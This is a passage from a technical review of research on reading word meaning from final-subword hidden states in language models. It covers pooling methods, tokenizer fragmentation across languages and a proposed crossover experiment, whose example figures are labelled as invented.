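*PoolBench* also compares pooling methods, but it uses three decoder models and scores whole texts, mostly of 300 to 500 tokens, for 17 properties such as academic tone or toxicity. Averaging the final subword of every word gave a mean AUROC of 0.769, compared with 0.770 for averaging all tokens and 0.764 for the last token of the passage. Averaging only the tokens inside names gave 0.738.

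These results don't rank pooling methods for single words. Most English words are one token long, so averaging the final subwords in a passage gives nearly the same vector as averaging all its tokens. Vectors taken from names do worse because a passage's tone is mostly in other words. This doesn't show whether averaging a name's tokens helps to recover that name, as it sometimes does in decoders.

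Small differences on this benchmark also deserve suspicion. The winning method, at 0.780, averages each quarter of the passage and then averages the four results. For quarters of equal length this is exactly the plain average:

$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{q=1}^{4}\left(\frac{4}{T}\sum_{i \in q} h_i\right) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} h_i$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens. Uneven quarters make some difference in the short texts used for two of the properties, but hardly any in a passage of 400 tokens. A lead of 0.01 between two nearly identical vectors is hard to credit to pooling.

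### Choosing a pooling method for word probes

For grammar in a suffixing language, the last subword is a sensible default in an encoder. For names, the average is safer than the first or last subword. Prefixing languages have no good default yet, so a study should test the first subword as well as the last and the average. Ács and colleagues recommend trying at least the first subword, the last subword and a learned method. The learned method needs a control with random labels, because its extra parameters can raise the score even when the encoder contains no more information.

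A study should also report its choice, together with the share of words that the tokenizer splits. In a one-token word, the first and last subwords are the same, so a difference between those two choices can come directly only from split words. If $p$ is their share, then roughly

$$\Delta_{\text{all words}} \approx p \cdot \Delta_{\text{split words}}$$

mBERT splits about 14 per cent of English words, and its part-of-speech accuracy in English differs by 0.2 points between the first and last subwords. On the split words alone, that would be about 1.4 points. A probe aimed at rare words or surnames reads mostly split words, so it would face something closer to the larger figure.

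## Words split into many tokens across languages and tokenizers

Tokenizers leave most English words whole but split most words in many other languages, often into many pieces. A probe's score at the last token then depends heavily on how well the model has combined those pieces. Such languages also tend to have less training text, so a low score can have several causes.

### Token counts in 111 languages

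Mehta and colleagues measured how much the Qwen3-30B-A3B tokenizer fragments texts translated into many languages. For each of 111 languages, they divided the number of tokens by the number in the English version. Odia, an Indian language with its own script, needs about ten times as many tokens as English, although the texts have similar numbers of characters. Hindi needs more than four times as many tokens as English.

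A language's script predicts these ratios better than the amount of available text does. Hindi has plenty of text, yet it is much more fragmented than many Latin-script languages that have less. Officially supported languages can also have long token sequences. Qwen3 supports Odia and Burmese, yet both are far more fragmented than Amharic and Māori, which it does not support.

Tokenizer training text is mostly in Latin script, so the vocabulary contains few long pieces in other scripts. The tokenizer splits characters it covers poorly into bytes. A Latin letter takes one byte, while a Chinese character takes three. An English token averages four or five characters, while Odia needs roughly two tokens per character, so the final subword of an Odia word may be only part of its last letter, with almost no meaning of its own.

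### Prefixes before whole words

Mehta and colleagues used the repeat test of Kaplan and colleagues to see how models assemble such words. They applied it to every run of adjacent tokens within a word, as well as to the whole word. A run from token $i$ to token $j$ passes if

$$S_{i:j} = \bigvee_{\ell} \mathrm{Match}\left(y_j^{\ell},\, t_{i:j}\right)$$

Here $y_j^{\ell}$ is the text the model generates when given the hidden state of token $j$ from layer $\ell$. Match is true if that text begins with the run, and $\bigvee$ means that a match at any one layer is enough.

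Prefixes tend to pass before whole words, as "Lay" did before "Layla". This order holds in several languages, including Gujarati, and fits the relays that Busigin and Pinter found in longer English words.

It is less clear that the model treats "Lay" as a unit. An output of "Layer" would also count as a match, and the model could pass by simply copying, as with whole words. Either way, a middle token is a poor place to read the whole word. If a tokenizer splits "caterpillar" after "cat", a probe at the first piece may read the animal "cat".

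### FragMend

Mehta and colleagues used these prefixes to shorten the input. They compared their method, FragMend, with the vocabulary expansion of Kaplan and colleagues, which they call Tokens2Words and which adds only whole words. FragMend works in four steps:

1. Collect every run of adjacent tokens in the words of a small text sample, and keep the runs that pass the repeat test.
2. Discard runs shorter than three characters. Such short items can make the tokenizer less efficient, and removing them raised scores on a reading test by up to 15 points.
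3. Give each remaining run an embedding, using a linear map from the hidden state at its last token in the earliest layer that passed. If the run is also a complete word, prefer the state from that word.
4. Train the embeddings on text in the target language, leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

With only 1,000 text sequences, FragMend added two to three times as many items as Tokens2Words. It saved more tokens in all 14 languages tested, but its effect on performance varied.

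| Languages | FragMend compared with Tokens2Words |
|---|---|
| Gujarati, Hindi, Serbian | Fewer tokens, no loss of performance |
| Odia, Burmese | Far fewer tokens, small loss |
| Amharic, Scottish Gaelic, Southern Sotho | Fewer tokens, consistent loss |

The quality of the new embeddings is an indirect test of the last token's hidden state. Mehta and colleagues compared embeddings made from that state with a plain average of the pieces' embeddings, using the same list of whole words. The last-token version did better in most languages with non-Latin scripts, by about 20 points in several, so the last token can hold more than a mixture of the pieces even in languages whose words are heavily fragmented. The plain average did best in Latin-script languages. These are benchmark scores after further training of the embeddings, so they don't measure how accurately a probe could read the word.

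The method did poorly in languages that Qwen3 does not support. Amharic words split into fewer tokens than Odia words but gave worse results, which suggests that a model's training in a language can matter more than the number of tokens. This comparison is not conclusive because it covers only two languages, which also differ in script and grammar.

### Four causes that travel together

A probe at the final subword may score lower in one language than in another because the words have more tokens, because they are rarer, because the model has seen less text in the language, or because the language has a more complex morphology or a script that the tokenizer handles badly. The repeat test of Kaplan and colleagues recovered far fewer words from Arabic Wikipedia than from English, and all four causes could have contributed.

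In *ALEE*, Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026) altered the meaning of English sentences, for example by adding a negation. They then checked whether embedding models, which turn a text into one vector, placed a translation closer to the original sentence or to the altered one. Accuracy was lower for languages with more tokens per text, with rank correlations of −0.516, −0.708 and −0.786 on three datasets covering up to 275 languages. But the amount of training text correlated with accuracy about as strongly, at 0.766 and 0.733 on the two datasets where they tested it.

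To separate the two, one would calculate the correlation between token count $t$ and accuracy $a$ with the amount of training text $d$ held fixed:

$$r_{ta \cdot d} = \frac{r_{ta} - r_{td}\, r_{ad}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{td}^2)(1 - r_{ad}^2)}}$$

If $r_{td}$ were −0.8, the correlation of −0.786 would shrink to about −0.45. This is only an illustration, because the published correlations cover different sets of languages. The vectors also represent whole sentences and come mostly from encoders, so the results don't directly concern the last token of a word.

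Comparing closely related languages removes some confounders. The six written varieties of Romansh, a Swiss language, share a script and much of their grammar. Michail and colleagues found a correlation of −0.986 between token count and accuracy across these varieties, but accuracy also fell roughly in line with the number of speakers. The correlation is weak evidence about the effect of fragmentation because it rests on six data points and the typical text's token count ranged only from 58 to 65 across varieties.

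Morphology is hard to isolate because it isn't a single quantity. Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025), in *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*, list other choices whose effects can be mistaken for those of morphology, including how researchers group languages, the tokenizer, and the size of its vocabulary relative to the training data. Hungarian, Turkish and Finnish are all agglutinative: they tend to add one ending for each grammatical feature. Yet the paper's F1 scores for how well tokenizers matched the boundaries between meaningful parts of words were 56 for Hungarian, 47 for Turkish and 25 for Finnish. Comparing agglutinative languages as a group with other languages would hide these differences.

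### The same text with a different split

Splitting the same text into tokens differently keeps word frequency, training data and morphology fixed. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) tests this in 27 languages and six benchmarks. The table shows the average share of normal performance that each model lost.

| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
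|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Languages with more tokens per word under the normal split were more sensitive to the change, so the high retention that Zheng and colleagues found in English does not hold in every language.

An unusual split puts token boundaries in unfamiliar places and usually adds tokens. Ghosh and Jyothi repeated one benchmark using only splits within 5 per cent of the normal length, and most of the performance loss remained. Unfamiliar boundaries can therefore do harm without extra tokens, so these tests are a poor guide to how a model handles a word that always has six tokens. The tests also provide little evidence about the most fragmented languages. Ghosh and Jyothi left Tamil, Gujarati and seven others out of the main comparison because Qwen's normal split is already close to single characters.

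They mostly measured the model's answers, but one test used the final hidden state of a sentence's last token to find the sentence's translation. Unusual splits made this less accurate too, especially in Thai. However, that state summarizes the whole sentence and doesn't isolate any one word.

Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, split one token into two, left the rest of the sentence unchanged, and measured how well OLMo-2-7B predicted a fixed continuation. Across 526 such splits, the median split made the continuation only about 10 per cent less likely (a rise in loss of 0.11 nats), and 39.2 per cent of splits made it more likely. The worst split made it about 56 times less likely (4.02 nats), so an average over many words can hide a few that the model handles very badly.

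The effect of further splits varied across the 16 sentences. Over 20 successive splits, each new split tended to degrade the output more than the last in nine sentences and less in four, with no clear trend in the other three. This experiment measured only output. Wolf and colleagues also trained probes, but at the end of the prompt, so they did not test whether the split word was readable at its own last token.

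When Yang and colleagues split text into single characters, each original token became one piece per character. The table gives the share of original tokens that they recovered from the hidden states at the best layer.

| Model | 2 characters | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

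In Qwen and Llama, words split into more tokens were harder to recover. Gemma showed no steady decline, so extra tokens do not always make a word harder to recover. Part of the decline in Qwen and Llama may have other causes. Longer words tend to be rarer, and the scoring rule probably favours short words because it accepts a match at any position in the text.

Pawar, Apte and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Words, Broken Performance*, left the splits as they were and gave each input a penalty for its split words. They compared penalties between questions that models answered correctly and incorrectly. Their best penalty was significantly higher for wrong answers in 17 of 28 combinations of model and task. However, it includes how improbable the pieces are under the model, so it also reflects how rare or unexpected the words are.

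A plain count of split words was significant in 12 combinations. In three others it was significant in the opposite direction, with more split words in the questions the model got right. Pawar and colleagues measured only output and describe tokenization as a weak cause of errors, which is a fair reading of these mixed results.

### Changing the tokenizer

Researchers can also train models on different tokenizers, so that each model learns its own splits as normal. For *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) trained 14 models of about a billion parameters that had the same architecture, starting values and mix of training text, and differed only in their tokenizer. They tested the models on simple questions in English, Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish, then added changes such as typing errors and missing accents.

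The model with the TokenMonster tokenizer, which has only 32,000 tokens learned from English text, lost 17 per cent of its accuracy on average, the smallest loss of any model. ByT5, which reads single bytes and so uses the most tokens per word, lost 22 per cent, less than most of the others. The worst model lost 27 per cent. The number of tokens per word did not explain the ranking. Altıntaş and colleagues suggest that TokenMonster does well because it splits different forms of a word more consistently.

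Every model trained on the same number of tokens, so those with longer tokens trained on more text. The byte model trained on about 100 gigabytes and the model with Gemma's tokenizer on about 471. When Altıntaş and colleagues trained four models on equal amounts of text instead, performance on the unaltered questions changed, but the differences in robustness remained. The tokenizers also differ in more than how finely they split words, so the design isolates the effect of the tokenizer as a whole, not of splitting alone. The study measured only the models' output.

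*Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) comes closest to separating the effect of splitting a string from the effect of its frequency. A tokenizer adds items to its vocabulary in order until it reaches a size limit. Items just inside and just outside the limit are therefore about equally common, but the model sees the first kind as one token and the second as several. The study found that models assign a string much more probability when it is a single token. Wilcox, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Using Information Theory to Characterize Prosodic Typology*, quote a difference of up to 2.7 times between one token and two. The tokenisation-bias experiments used mostly small English models and measured the probability of writing the string, which may not depend on how well the model reads it.

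The best comparison for hidden states is still between mT5 and ByT5. Probes at the last position did about equally well in both, although ByT5 splits words into many more pieces. These probes tested for grammatical features in encoders, so the result may not hold for facts about names in a decoder.

### Probes at the final subword across languages

Few studies have probed decoder models in several languages for a word's attributes at its final subword. The closest is Li and Subramani's, which covers six languages and mostly decoder models. The accuracy of their probes for a word's base form fell far more with depth in Turkish than in Russian or Chinese, where it was still 60 to 80 per cent in the later layers. Their probes for inflection stayed at about 80 to 90 per cent accuracy in Turkish and mostly above 90 per cent in the other languages.

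Li and Subramani attribute the errors to word frequency. Common words were easier in every language, and rare words accounted for most errors. Turkish was the most sensitive to frequency because its many word forms leave a long tail of rare ones. Fragmentation could also explain the errors, since Turkish words tend to have many endings, and Li and Subramani do not break down their main results by token count to separate the two explanations.

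Wilcox and colleagues did vary the token count, in a study of speech. They used language models to predict the pitch of spoken words in ten languages and estimated how much information the text gives about pitch:

$$\mathrm{MI}(P;W) = H(P) - H(P \mid W)$$

where $H(P)$ is the uncertainty about the pitch $P$ and $H(P \mid W)$ is what remains once the model has the text $W$. For split words they read the last token, in the decoder mGPT and the encoder mBERT. When they removed words with many tokens, the estimate rose for most languages, though not all.

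This result is correlational evidence that heavily split words are harder to read at their last token. But removing them also removes rare and long words, whose pitch may be less predictable for other reasons, and it shrinks the dataset. Wilcox and colleagues also trained the language models together with the predictor, so the result doesn't describe an unchanged hidden state.

Fine-tuning a model changes its exposure to a language while keeping the words, script and tokenizer the same. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) used the logit lens to compare how early layers assemble words before and after fine-tuning. Assembly improved in Arabic and German but got worse in Chinese. Exposure can therefore make a word more or less readable even when its tokens stay the same. Fine-tuning also increases exposure to particular words, so it cannot separate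 the effect of word frequency from that of the total amount of text in the language.

### A crossover test

The TokSuite models would allow a better test. It could use two of the models, X and Y, with one set of Turkish nouns that X splits into two tokens and Y into four, and a second set with the opposite pattern. Each noun would be compared with itself across the two models, so its meaning would be the same and its frequency in the source text nearly the same. Each model was also trained on its own splits from the start, so neither would be tested on unfamiliar token boundaries.

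For each model, a researcher can train probes at the final subword to predict a simple property, such as whether the noun names a living thing. The training nouns should differ from the test nouns and include equal numbers of two-token and four-token nouns. The researcher should put each noun in the same sentence and use validation nouns to choose the best layer separately for each model and token count. The accuracies below are invented.

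| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| First set | 88% (two tokens) | 78% (four tokens) |
| Second set | 79% (four tokens) | 81% (two tokens) |

If $a_X(1)$ is the accuracy of model X on the first set, the effect of the split is

$$\frac{1}{2}\Big[\big(a_X(1) - a_Y(1)\big) + \big(a_Y(2) - a_X(2)\big)\Big] = \frac{10 + 2}{2} = 6 \text{ points}$$

The first set alone would give a difference of 10 points, but four of those are due to X being the better model overall. Averaging the two differences cancels that advantage if it is the same for both sets. With 400 nouns in each set, the margin of error would be about four points.

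Repeating the test in English, Italian and Farsi would show whether the drop in accuracy from extra tokens depends on the language. Researchers should compare the effect of the split rather than raw accuracy, which also reflects training data and morphology. Artificially splitting the two-token nouns into four tokens would then measure how much further unfamiliar boundaries lower accuracy.

### Choosing layers and reporting results

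Until such results exist, a study should report accuracy separately for each number of tokens. An overall score is a weighted average,

$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_k p_k\, a_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of words with $k$ tokens and $a_k$ is the accuracy on them. Suppose a probe in two languages is right for 90 per cent of words with one or two tokens and 75 per cent of longer ones. If short words make up 80 per cent of the test in one language and 30 per cent in the other, the overall scores will be 87 and 79.5 per cent. The whole gap comes from the mix of words, and a table by token count would make that obvious. A further breakdown by frequency would help to show whether the longer words are difficult because they are long or because they are rare.

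Longer words also require searching deeper layers. Busigin and Pinter measured these depths for English words of up to six tokens, and many words in Odia or Burmese will exceed that. Extending their figures to words of 15 or 20 tokens would be a guess.

Comparing languages at one fixed layer is therefore unsafe, because it can put the language whose words split into more tokens at a disadvantage, just as it can with rare names. It is better to choose the layer on validation words for each language and range of token counts, then publish the accuracy at every layer. A delay will appear as an accuracy curve that rises at later layers but reaches the same height. If the curve stays lower at every layer, the probe can't recover as much from the last token, and the cause may be word frequency or training data instead of the split.
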